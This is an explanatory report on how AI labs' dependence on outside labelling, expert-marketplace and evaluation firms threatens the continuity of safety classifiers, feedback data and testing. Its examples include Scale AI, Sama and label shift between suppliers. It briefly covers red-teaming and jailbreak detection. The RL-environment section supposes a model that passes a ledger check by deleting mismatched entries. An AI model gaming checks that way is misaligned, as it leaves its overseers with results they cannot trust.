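# Continuity risks when AI safety work depends on outside contractors

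## What outside contractors supply to a safety pipeline

AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, pay outsiders to do part of their safety work, including labeling harmful text, comparing model answers, building practice tasks and testing for dangerous abilities before release. The safety pipeline is the chain of data, training, testing and monitoring that a lab uses to make a model safe and check that it is. A supplier is any outside firm or body that does part of that work, whether it is listed in the contract as a vendor, contractor or partner.

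Suppliers close, change owners, get hacked and sometimes do bad work. Several had such problems publicly in 2025 and 2026, and the press covered the lost contracts and paused projects in some detail. There is much less evidence on whether any safeguard got worse as a result. Whether a supplier's problems weaken a safeguard depends on what the supplier delivers and where in the pipeline it is used.

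### One safeguard from start to finish

A safety classifier is a model that reads prompts or outputs and flags or blocks those that break a written policy. The fullest public account of building one is *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. It describes a classifier that stops Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

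The work begins with a written policy that defines what the classifier should allow and block, which Anthropic calls a constitution. A lab may pay chemists or biologists for advice at this step, but it normally writes the policy itself.

The next input is labelled examples, which are conversations marked as harmful or harmless. Labs typically buy these labels from a firm whose workers read the conversations and mark them according to the lab's policy. Anthropic instead used a language model to generate the training data from the constitution. Since the best-documented case did not rely on a labelling firm for this step, such a firm's collapse would not necessarily disable a lab's classifiers.

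Training comes third, and it requires buying little except computing power. Cunningham and colleagues trained small Claude models further on the labelled examples and chose a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an exchange. In their experiments, they set the threshold to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In the finished system, a first check that uses very little computing power runs on all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a second check that uses more.

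Outsiders help test the safeguard before release. Red-teamers, who try to break the safeguard, spent more than 1,700 hours on the systems in the paper. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, which covers the first generation of the classifier, Sharma and colleagues (2025) credit HackerOne with supporting the red-teaming. HackerOne runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws. They also thank Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute for attacking prototypes.

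Red-teaming takes so much labour because high-risk vulnerabilities turn up rarely. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on its first replacement. If the second test had been a tenth of the size, and assuming finds come at a steady random rate, they would have found nothing about four times in five, even though the flaws were still there. When a contractor withdraws and testing shrinks, a system can therefore appear to pass because too few queries were run.

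It also matters who does the testing. Nobody in the paid programme found one method that got an intermediate, two-stage version to answer every target question in full. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on most questions in an area, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The last stages are monitoring the classifier and updating it. Anthropic ran the new system silently on live traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of that traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the first generation. The traffic belongs to the lab, so the trial stays in-house, but a lab can pay outside reviewers to read samples of what the classifier flags and to label fresh examples when the policy changes. It will also need fresh examples because classifiers become less effective as attackers learn. Further attacks on the first generation exposed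 weaknesses, and Anthropic had a new design a year after the first paper. The loss of a supplier may therefore cause no problems until the next update.

Sloppy labels could also teach a classifier to trigger on harmless requests. Anthropic reports that its Claude Fable 5 model scores about as well as the more capable Mythos 5 where its safety classifiers don't trigger, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.8 where they do. Such false positives could therefore give ordinary users worse performance needlessly.

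### How a human judgement becomes a training signal

Labs use feedback data to train the main model itself towards preferred behaviour, whereas a classifier is a safeguard outside that model. The data are human or AI judgements of model answers. Typically, a worker sees one question with two answers and picks the better or safer one.

No workforce could judge every answer that a model produces during training, so the lab trains a reward model: a second model that learns from the workers' picks to score answers by itself. In the standard method, the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

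1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a worker prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the workers' choices. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

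Once a reward model has been trained on the workers' ratings, it applies their judgement to huge numbers of answers that no human will read. It also repeats their mistakes. If workers habitually rate a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one, the model learns to be confident and wrong, and replacing the workers later does not undo it.

An RL environment is a practice task scored automatically rather than by a human judge. For example, the model might reconcile a ledger in a copy of an accounting program while a script checks that the books balance. The model attempts the task many times, and its scores guide its training. If the script also passes a ledger with the mismatched entries deleted, the model may learn to delete them.

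An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, often before release. Its tasks can look just like those in an RL environment, but the results go to the people who decide whether and how to release the model instead of back into training.

Anthropic pays outside workers for several of these purposes. According to a passage in its published documentation for Claude Opus 4.8, reproduced by ConductAtlas, workers from outside platforms do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic therefore still uses people to compare answers and attack its models, although it generates its classifier's training data by machine.

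### Who the suppliers are

Managed labelling firms recruit workers, train them on the client's guidelines, check the output and deliver finished labels. Scale AI, founded in 2016, began with contractors who labelled text and images and later added people with doctorates and nursing degrees (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). Sama, another managed labelling firm, has long employed labellers in Kenya. Surge AI is probably among the largest. Sacra's *Surge AI* puts its annualised revenue at $1.2 billion in 2024, with about a dozen frontier labs driving the growth, though this is an outside estimate and two years old. Buteau, in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, describes Surge as a quality-managed operator but warns that there is less public first-hand evidence on it than on some of its peers.

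Expert marketplaces find lawyers, doctors and other specialists and match them to labs' projects. The largest is Mercor, for which Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, announced a $750 million funding round at a $20 billion valuation and claimed a network of more than five million experts. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026. Handshake, which started as a job site for graduates, reached nearly $1 billion of gross annualised revenue from AI training in spring 2026, up from $550 million in January, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

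These firms depend on the labs at least as much as the labs depend on them. About 91% of Mercor's $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026 came from AI model companies, and Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. A supplier with so few customers and such thin margins could shrink quickly if two or three labs stopped buying from it.

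Makers of RL environments build the practice tasks. Deeptune spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on before Mercor bought it in July 2026. A lab that had used Mercor for experts and Deeptune for environments would then have had one supplier instead of two, without signing a new contract. Snorkel AI, which sells a broader range of training data, raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

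Outside evaluation firms and other organisations test AI models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies and safety officials describe the research community behind this work as small and close-knit. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, says it takes no funding from frontier labs, but Anthropic still cites METR's testing to support its own assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Booz Allen, the defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients, and Irregular, a security company, has tested models for four labs.

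Finally, a company can get a ready-made safety classifier. Microsoft sells content filtering as a cloud service, and Meta has released its Llama Guard classifiers for anyone to download. The difference matters for continuity because a company can keep running a downloaded classifier whatever happens to its maker, but loses a cloud filter if the seller stops running it.

### Three ways to fail

A supplier can stop working for the lab because it closes, changes owner or loses the contract. It can also leak what the lab entrusted to it, or do poor work. The table lists the expected effects of each failure, given how the pipeline works.

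| Failure | Safety classifier | Feedback data | Evaluation | When the lab notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier goes | The current version keeps running if the lab hosts it; the refresh stalls | The next training round waits, or reuses old data | The test slips, shrinks or drops out | At once |
| The supplier leaks | Attackers learn where the policy draws its lines | Rivals learn how the lab trains | Models may train on the test questions, which inflates later scores | Days to months, often from somebody else |
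| The supplier does poor work | The classifier misses harmful text or blocks harmless text | The reward model learns the wrong preference | A dangerous model passes, or a safe one fails | Weeks, or never |

Losing a supplier is the most noticeable failure, but it does the least immediate damage. Staff at the lab get an email, and the classifier in service works as well as it did the day before. Problems build during the requalification time, which is how long it takes a replacement to deliver work of accepted quality. Poor work is harder to notice because the labels still arrive on schedule and in the right format, and the lab trains on them.

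Labs usually guard against bad labels by mixing gold items, tasks whose right answer they already know, into a labeller's work. This catches people who click at random, but it is much worse at catching errors that the gold answers share, for instance when the same people wrote those answers and misread the policy.

### One fuse, three ways to boil water

A kitchen that relies on an electric kettle to boil water has a single point of failure, because it has no other way to boil water if the kettle breaks. Adding a microwave and an electric hob provides two backups, but if all three appliances depend on the same fuse, none of them will work when it blows. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly separate things.

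A backup supplier offers less protection when it can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose two suppliers each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1% of years. If two of those ten percentage points instead come from a shared cause, each supplier is as reliable as before, but both fail in about 2.7% of years, and the shared cause accounts for three-quarters of those double failures. Adding a third supplier exposed to the same cause would not protect against it.

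A shared point of failure in a safety pipeline could be a pool of specialists who sign up with several marketplaces, or a piece of software that every supplier runs. For the industry as a whole, it can also be a supplier that several AI companies use. Mercor's clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its data breach in March 2026 put several competitors' training methods at risk at once, as The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) pointed out.

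### What labs disclose

Labs publish very little about who supplies them, which makes it hard for outsiders to identify contractors whose failure would disrupt several labs at once. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness, and the average was about 41. Companies averaged 31% on how they acquire training data, which includes who produces the human-made part and under what instructions. xAI scored zero, OpenAI 8%, Anthropic 25% and Google 33%. IBM scored 100%, so disclosure is evidently possible.

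Anthropic gets its human-generated data from internal teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors", according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, and it treats all further details as proprietary. Outsiders sometimes learn more by accident. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly Surge AI's, that listed which websites gig workers should use while helping to train Claude. The file was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider flagged it.

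Anthropic and OpenAI do better on risk testing, at 60% each, in a category that includes naming outside evaluators. But none of the 100 indicators covers who labels the data for a safety classifier, so even a perfect score wouldn't show who does that work. When OpenAI dropped Scale AI in June 2025, its spokesperson told Metz that Scale had met only a small fraction of its data needs. That may well be true, but outsiders couldn't check it or find out whether the small fraction included the safety labels.

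## Suppliers that change owners, lose contracts or close

Scale AI lost several of its biggest customers within days in June 2025, although it had plenty of money. Sama, which had labelled toxic text for OpenAI, was selling off its assets by November 2026. Scale is still in business and Sama is closing, but customers of both had to find and train a replacement.

### Scale AI after Meta bought in

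On 12 June 2025 Meta announced that it would pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. It also hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI unit. *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* (Nguyen, 2025) reports that the shares carried no voting rights but that Wang kept a seat on Scale's board.

This gave Scale's other customers a conflict of interest to worry about. A labelling firm sees what a lab wants its next model to do, and if it labels data for a safety classifier, it also sees what the lab counts as unsafe. Garrett Lord, who runs the rival supplier Handshake, compared the situation to a carmaker letting competitors walk through its factory. The worry seems reasonable, although Lord stood to gain customers from it.

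Within hours of the announcement, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties and had already talked to Scale's rivals. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Google did not respond when Fortune asked about it. Google had spent $150 million with Scale in 2024, by Nguyen's account, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025) adds that Microsoft and xAI were reportedly looking to pull back too.

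OpenAI at first said it would keep working with Scale. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Paris that OpenAI bought data from many firms, and that labs would slow innovation if they cut each other off over acquisitions. About a week later, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing Scale out. OpenAI's spokesperson told Metz that the company had started winding down the work before the deal, having decided over the previous six to twelve months that Scale lacked the expertise it needed. Forbes had already reported a wind-down lasting months, which supports this account. Meta's investment probably sped up an exit that was already under way. By then OpenAI was relying more on newer suppliers such as Mercor, which brought a different risk. Mercor had a data breach the next spring, which led Meta to pause its work there.

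Jason Droege, Scale's interim chief executive, responded to the worries by saying that "Scale remains, unequivocally, an independent company". In CNBC's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025), the finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, said that Scale was "not captive to Meta". Both were talking about control, but customers were mostly worried about what Meta might learn. One former employee said people inside Scale were concerned about what access Meta might get to past projects. Most contracts required Scale to delete the data when a project ended, but employees could still remember what they had worked on. Wang took roughly ten employees with him to Meta, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Nobody has shown that Meta learned a rival's secrets this way.

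Within days, some Scale contractors who had worked on projects for Google or xAI found little or no work on their dashboards. GovTech's *Bay Area AI Company Cuts Staffing Following $14.3B Meta Investment* reports that in July Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. In a memo to staff quoted in OODA Loop's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment*, Droege mostly blamed hiring too many people too quickly, but also mentioned "shifts in market demand".

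Scale then did fine commercially. It signed two US defence contracts worth up to about $200 million in total. In November 2025 Cinelli said the data business had grown every month since the deal and that Scale still worked with all the major labs, although its website did not list OpenAI, Google or xAI as customers. Scale told Forbes its revenue was just under $1 billion in 2025, up from $870 million the year before. Meanwhile, Droege had moved investment away from labelling and towards building AI applications for large companies and government agencies. A lab that checked Scale's accounts for signs of trouble would have found a healthy company that was investing less and less in the work the lab was buying.

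As far as outsiders can tell, Scale's customers mostly lost time. Other firms were eager to take the work. The chief executive of Turing, another data supplier, claimed $50 million in potential contracts within two weeks, and Lord said that demand at Handshake had tripled overnight. Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus* cites a Handshake update that describes labelling as a commodity service with low switching costs. Handshake has an interest in making that claim, since it gains when customers switch. The claim is also more plausible for ranking everyday chatbot answers than for applying a lab's private definition of dangerous chemistry. Customers leaving Scale were also all calling the same few rivals that month, which probably limited their choice of staff and weakened their bargaining position.

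No lab has publicly reported that leaving Scale weakened a filter, worsened its feedback data or delayed a release. But labs disclose little about their suppliers, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

### Sama walks away from sensitive content

Sama lost its business more slowly, and at first it withdrew from work by choice. The San Francisco company, which has a large office in Nairobi, began labelling data for Meta, then called Facebook, in 2017. About 1,500 staff did that work, according to Vota (2026) in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*. In 2019 Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, led an attempt to form a union. Sama fired Motaung and says this was for bullying and coercing colleagues. Sama's dismissal letter stated that Motaung's actions had put the relationship with Facebook at great risk, which suggests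 how much that customer mattered.

OpenAI hired Sama in late 2021 to label text for a safety classifier that would detect hate speech, violence and sexual abuse. The best account, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), draws on internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages that November, and about three dozen people labelled them in three teams, one for each subject. They took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. All four interviewees said the job had left them mentally scarred.

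Sama cancelled its work for OpenAI in February 2022 and delivered the last batch in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end. Its official reason was a separate pilot project, in which OpenAI had asked it to collect images and then, according to Sama, added some illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Managers gave workers a different reason, which was TIME's exposé of Sama's moderation work for Facebook, published on 14 February. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that they would be winding down the OpenAI work. Both explanations may be true. OpenAI got only a few weeks' warning.

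The contracts were worth about $200,000, but OpenAI put their eventual value at about $150,000. At $12.50 an hour, the missing $50,000 would have bought 4,000 hours of labelling, or roughly twelve nine-hour shifts for the whole team. This crude estimate suggests that OpenAI lost less labelling than one might expect from contracts that ended eight months early. OpenAI eventually built the detector into ChatGPT, which it released that November, so the detector evidently worked well enough to use. Nobody has published a test of whether the missing labels would have improved it.

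In January 2023 Sama gave up all content moderation and language work to concentrate on labelling images. It declined to renew a $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook, and about 200 people in Nairobi lost their jobs. *Sama quits the content moderation game, fires 3% of staff*, published by htxt, reported that Meta said it would ensure "no impact on our ability to review content", but observed that a March deadline left Meta little time to find a replacement. Sama said it had spent the past year helping clients to move, so Meta may have had more warning than the announcement suggests.

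### How Sama came to close

Sama carried on labelling images and video for Meta, including footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. In February 2026 Swedish newspapers reported that workers in Nairobi were reviewing intimate scenes the glasses had recorded. For *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed one of Sama's night-shift workers, who recalled Meta emptying the work queues around midnight on the day the story came out.

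Meta then ended the contract, and on 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Sama tried and failed to persuade Meta to keep the contract. Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000 Kenyan* (2026) reports that the workers had six days' notice. The worker Arends interviewed said staff heard that Meta ended the contract because of the newspaper story, but according to AI Directory, Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards.

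On 9 November TIME reported that Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets. A letter to creditors seen by Perrigo (2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*) blamed litigation, much of which concerned the Facebook moderation work. According to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026), about 200 former moderators sued in 2023 over low pay, long hours and poor mental health support, seeking $1.6 billion, and the case was still open in April 2026. Sama has defended its practices, saying that it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Its 2021 funding round raised $70 million, according to YesPress, a site that hosts promotional company profiles. Liability for even a twentieth of the moderators' claim would have exceeded that amount, at $80 million.

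It's hard to say how much of Sama's collapse was due to the lawsuits and how much to losing Meta as a customer. The two probably made each other worse, since losing Meta would have left Sama with less money for lawyers. The length of the litigation should worry anyone who buys from a labelling firm. Sama stopped moderating Facebook in March 2023 and was still in court over that work more than three years later. A carmaker that had only paid Sama to draw boxes around pedestrians would have lost its supplier partly because of work Sama had done for another customer.

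The pressure will continue after Sama is gone. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, wants compensation for the workers and tighter regulation of the outsourcing industry. The group complains that the present model leaves workers to seek redress from a contractor. A liquidated contractor has little left to pay claims with, so future claimants have more reason to pursue the customer. That might be fair to the workers, but it would also make big technology companies quicker to drop a supplier at the first sign of a scandal.

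### Why safety work may be the first to go

Sama's history suggests that a supplier in trouble may drop safety work first. Workers who spend their shifts reading descriptions of child abuse may suffer psychological harm, talk to journalists and sue. The business was small compared with these risks. OpenAI's contracts were worth $200,000, and the jobs Sama cut when it left moderation were only about 3% of its workforce. A manager who wanted to protect the rest of the company would have good reason to drop this work and keep safer work, such as labeling pictures of traffic.

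A lab needs to consider whether its supplier will keep doing the work, as well as whether it will stay in business. Sama stayed in business for more than four years after it stopped labelling toxic text for OpenAI. A lab could reduce this risk by paying enough to make the work worth the trouble, and the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid clearly wasn't enough.

This argument rests heavily on one company, Sama, which has since returned to AI safety work. The YesPress profile lists human feedback, model evaluation and red-teaming among Sama's services. The argument also matters less to labs that, like Anthropic, generate classifier examples by machine.

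### When one lab's exit costs another lab its supplier

Some of a labelling firm's costs don't shrink when a customer leaves. Suppose a supplier earns $100 million a year, $40 million of it from one customer. It pays its labellers $65 million, spends $30 million on offices, security, software and managers, and keeps $5 million. If that customer leaves and the firm immediately lays off a matching share of its labellers, its revenue falls to $60 million and its wages to $39 million, but its overheads stay at $30 million, so it loses $9 million a year. To break even, it has to charge its remaining customers 15% more or cut the management and security they are paying for. Either could drive away a second customer, which would increase the losses.

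Something like this may have happened to Sama. When Meta left, Sama said it would continue with data annotation and model evaluation, but seven months later it no longer had any services to sell. Its customers had included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to the YesPress profile, although it's unclear which of them were still buying in 2026. Meta's decision was understandable from its own point of view, and it had no particular reason to consider the effect on other companies' projects.

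Scale survived the same kind of shock because it was in a stronger financial position. Google's $150 million was about 17% of the revenue that Scale later reported for 2024, and Cinelli said in November 2025 that Scale had $1 billion on its balance sheet. Scale also had government work that it could expand. It would be useful to ask any supplier what share of its revenue comes from its largest customer, and how many months of overheads it could pay without that customer.

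Friar's remarks in Paris seem more reasonable than OpenAI's change of position suggested, because if every lab abandons a supplier as soon as a rival invests in it, all the labs end up with fewer suppliers. But a lab that stays with the supplier for the common good bears the whole risk of a leak while its competitors share the benefit, so it's not surprising that the labs left.

Laid-off labellers keep their skills, and another firm could hire them. Arends cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research centre, of almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. A randomised trial that Vota describes also offers some evidence that Sama's workers do well elsewhere. Young people in Nairobi who got training and a referral to Sama earned 37% more than the comparison group, and those who had worked there and left still reported higher earnings. But they left one at a time while Sama was hiring.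 As Vota points out, nobody has measured what happens when 1,108 people with the same skills look for work in the same month. If they take jobs in call centres and shops, the next lab that wants an experienced team in Nairobi will have to build a new one.

### What leaves with a supplier

No public source shows a safeguard getting worse because Scale or Sama stopped working for a lab. Labs usually keep the finished labels, but they can lose the means to produce more like them and to check the old ones.

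The most obvious loss when a supplier closes is its workers. Vota cites figures showing that average tenure at Sama's delivery centre was 25 months in 2020. At that rate, the firm would replace about 4% of its workers each month, and experienced colleagues could train the new ones. A closure removes everyone at once, including the people who could train replacements. A lab whose supplier used freelancers may lose fewer of them, since some will probably join the next marketplace the lab uses.

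When labellers leave, they take their rulings on hard cases with them. No written policy covers everything, so labellers ask questions, team leaders answer them and the answers become habits. In early March 2022, with the OpenAI project already ending, a Sama labeller asked OpenAI whether to label a sexually explicit story as sexual violence when one character plainly did not consent at first but later seemed to join in. The document that Perrigo saw contains no reply. Somebody presumably still had to choose a label. If the reasoning wasn't written down, a new supplier would have to settle the question again and might settle it differently, so the classifier would learn from conflicting labels.

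Whether a lab also loses its tools when it loses a supplier depends on who owns them. For the Meta work, the labeller told Arends, "Everything was on their software, everything was on their apps", and only the time tracking was Sama's, so Meta kept its tools when it left. Customers who ran their projects on SamaHub, Sama's own platform for sampling and reporting, would need to get their material out before the servers shut down. Owning the tools protects a lab from its supplier, but it also lets the lab leave overnight, as Meta did when it emptied the queues, and a supplier whose customers can do that is more likely to fail.

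Labs can easily overlook records of who labelled what, because nobody needs them until something goes wrong. Suppose one person on a twelve-person hate speech team misread the policy for a month. Sama said its workers labelled 70 passages a shift, so over twenty shifts that person would have labelled 1,400 passages and the whole team 16,800. If the lab has the records, it can have just those 1,400 passages relabelled; otherwise it has to recheck all 16,800 or accept the errors. Asking for an anonymous worker number with every label would cost almost nothing at the start of a contract, and it's much easier than trying to get the numbers from a liquidator after the supplier has closed.

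## What happens to a safety classifier when its supplier goes

When a labelling firm is no longer available, a lab that trained its own classifier on the firm's labels mainly loses the means to update that classifier. A company that rents a classifier as an online service can lose the classifier itself, or find that the seller has changed it.

### How a classifier ages when nobody updates it

A classifier that nobody touches gives the same answer to the same message for years. It gets worse because people start sending different messages.

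In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023 to measure how well a detector works without updates. They trained it on the first month's prompts. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose more than 25-fold, from 0.2% to 5.5%. A real classifier might get worse faster, since the study assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and weren't trying to get round it.

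They also tested whether the detector could work without new human labels. Each week it labelled the latest prompts itself and then trained on those labels. When set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, this version caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, the same share as a version retrained on human labels. Without retraining, the detector caught 95.8%. So a lab could probably lose its labelling firm for some months without much damage, as long as attacks change slowly. Self-labelling fails when a completely new kind of attack appears, because a detector that labels the attack harmless will then train on that error and keep missing it. A lab therefore needs its labellers most just after a new kind of attack appears, and it can't predict when that will happen.

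New topics can also make a safety classifier less accurate. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guard models, which are ready-made safety classifiers, in eight subject areas and found that each was good in some areas and poor in others. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, one classifier ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 pair in 250. When Fomin held back a whole collection for testing, this happened in about 1 pair in 11. The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the collections by features such as email formatting. If a lab changes suppliers and the new firm delivers mostly harmful examples in its own house style, the classifier may learn the style instead of the harm.

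Guard models can do very badly on unfamiliar prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard correctly judged 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by just 6.5 percentage points. Ageing doesn't explain all of Qwen3Guard's drop, because nearly all the new prompts were harmful and many were disguised as business or research requests, which would have made them hard for an up-to-date classifier too.

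Words also change their meaning. In Britain, "gammon" used to mean only ham but is now also a political insult. According to *HALTT* (2026), earlier studies consistently found that the performance of hate speech classifiers drops sharply on text written long before or after their training data. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. The F1 score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which combines the share of hateful posts caught with the share of flags that were right, fell from 0.76 on the 2017 posts to 0.60 on the 2022 posts.

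The fall in F1 is weaker evidence of ageing than it looks, because most of it comes from a lower share of hateful posts in the 2022 data. F1 drops when there is less hate to find, even if the classifier is as good as before. One of the models apparently called every post harmless, and its scores imply that about half of the 2017 posts were hateful, compared with about 29% of the 2022 posts. If GPT-4o had made errors at the same rates in 2022 as in 2017, its F1 would still have fallen to about 0.64.

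The evidence on languages is mixed. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models in English and ten African languages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, which reads a written policy each time it judges a conversation, had an F1 of 97 out of 100 in English but 78 when both the policy and the conversation were in an African language. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) instead tested the main models' own behaviour. It found that frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave unsafe answers about equally often in languages with plenty of training text, such as English and Italian, and in languages with little, such as Bengali and Swahili, with gaps of no more than one percentage point. A lab that expands into Swahili may therefore find that its chatbot handles the language better than the separate classifier guarding it.

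Some classifiers read the main model's internal activity instead of the text, so a new version of the model can suddenly break them. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, imitated a model update by adding a little noise to this internal data. The classifier then did no better than chance, and it made 72% of its errors with high confidence, so a lab watching its confidence scores might not have noticed. The researchers didn't test a real update, and they warn that one may behave differently. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports a milder effect from a real change. Altering only the date in a small Llama model's instructions raised the share of harmful prompts that a monitor missed from 2.4% to between 3.7% and 4.4% on the worst plausible dates. A lab that has kept its old messages and labels can retrain and recheck such a classifier without a supplier,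 because the correct labels haven't changed.

### Why a new supplier's labels differ

When the lab finds a replacement, it may see label shift between suppliers, where the labels change only because different people are doing the labelling. The new team interprets the same policy and messages differently.

It's easy to underestimate this shift by counting how often two teams agree. Most messages are harmless, so two labellers who each flagged 2% of messages at random would agree 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

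κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of messages on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags a message. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By the usual convention, a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 is fair agreement, 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate, 0.6 to 0.8 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect.

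The best public data on how safety labels vary between groups of people come from Google. Part of *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers recruited 123 Americans of varied age, sex and ethnicity, and each answered 16 safety questions about every conversation. After removing 19 people for careless work, the researchers had ratings from 104 people for each conversation. Google's trust and safety experts also labelled the same 350 conversations.

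The experts and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% only the experts saw a problem, and in 4% only the crowd did. Those figures put kappa at no more than about 0.36, whatever share of the conversations the experts called unsafe. A lab that moved its labelling from experts like these to a crowd like this one would lose a lot of its harmful examples, even if everyone worked carefully.

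Two ordinary labelling firms would probably agree with each other more often. Many of the conversations were deliberately provocative, which makes them harder to judge than everyday traffic, and a labelling firm would normally train its staff on the lab's policy first.

### Ten thousand messages labelled twice

Suppose 200 of 10,000 messages break the lab's policy. The old supplier's workers flag 90% of those 200 and 1% of the harmless messages. The new supplier's workers flag 80% and 3%.

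| | Old labellers | New labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 180 | 160 |
| Violations missed | 20 | 40 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 98 | 294 |
| Total flags | 278 | 454 |
| Share of flags that are right | 65% | 35% |

The new labellers miss twice as many violations, but a routine quality check might not catch this. If the lab drew its gold items at random from ordinary traffic, the old team would get about 99% of them right and the new team about 97%. Both scores would look excellent, because nearly all the items are harmless messages that almost anyone would label correctly.

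The effect of changing labellers depends on how the lab sets the classifier's threshold. If the lab sets it to flag the same share of messages as the labellers did, the classifier flags the top 4.5% of scores with the new labels, up from 2.8% with the old ones, so the threshold drops. A classifier that copies the new labellers faithfully would then flag 63% more messages but catch 11% fewer violations, and anyone tracking only the number of flags would think the safeguard had become stricter.

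The lab might instead keep the threshold at a fixed score, say 0.5. A well-trained classifier's score is roughly the chance that the labellers would flag the message. Let q be the chance that a message really breaks the policy, and suppose the labellers make mistakes at random. The score is then 0.9q + 0.01(1 − q) with the old labels and 0.8q + 0.03(1 − q) with the new ones. To reach 0.5, q has to be 55% with the old labels and 61% with the new ones, so the classifier now lets through some messages it used to stop. At a threshold of 0.05, which a lab might choose for a very dangerous topic, the classifier now blocks some messages it used to let through, because q has to reach only 2.6%, compared with 4.5% before.

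In this example the lab can restore the old standard by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.45, because random mistakes change the scores but not the order of the messages. Real labellers also make consistent mistakes. If the new team labels every question about painkiller doses as drug abuse, the classifier will learn to do the same, and no threshold can fix that. The lab has to find and correct those labels.

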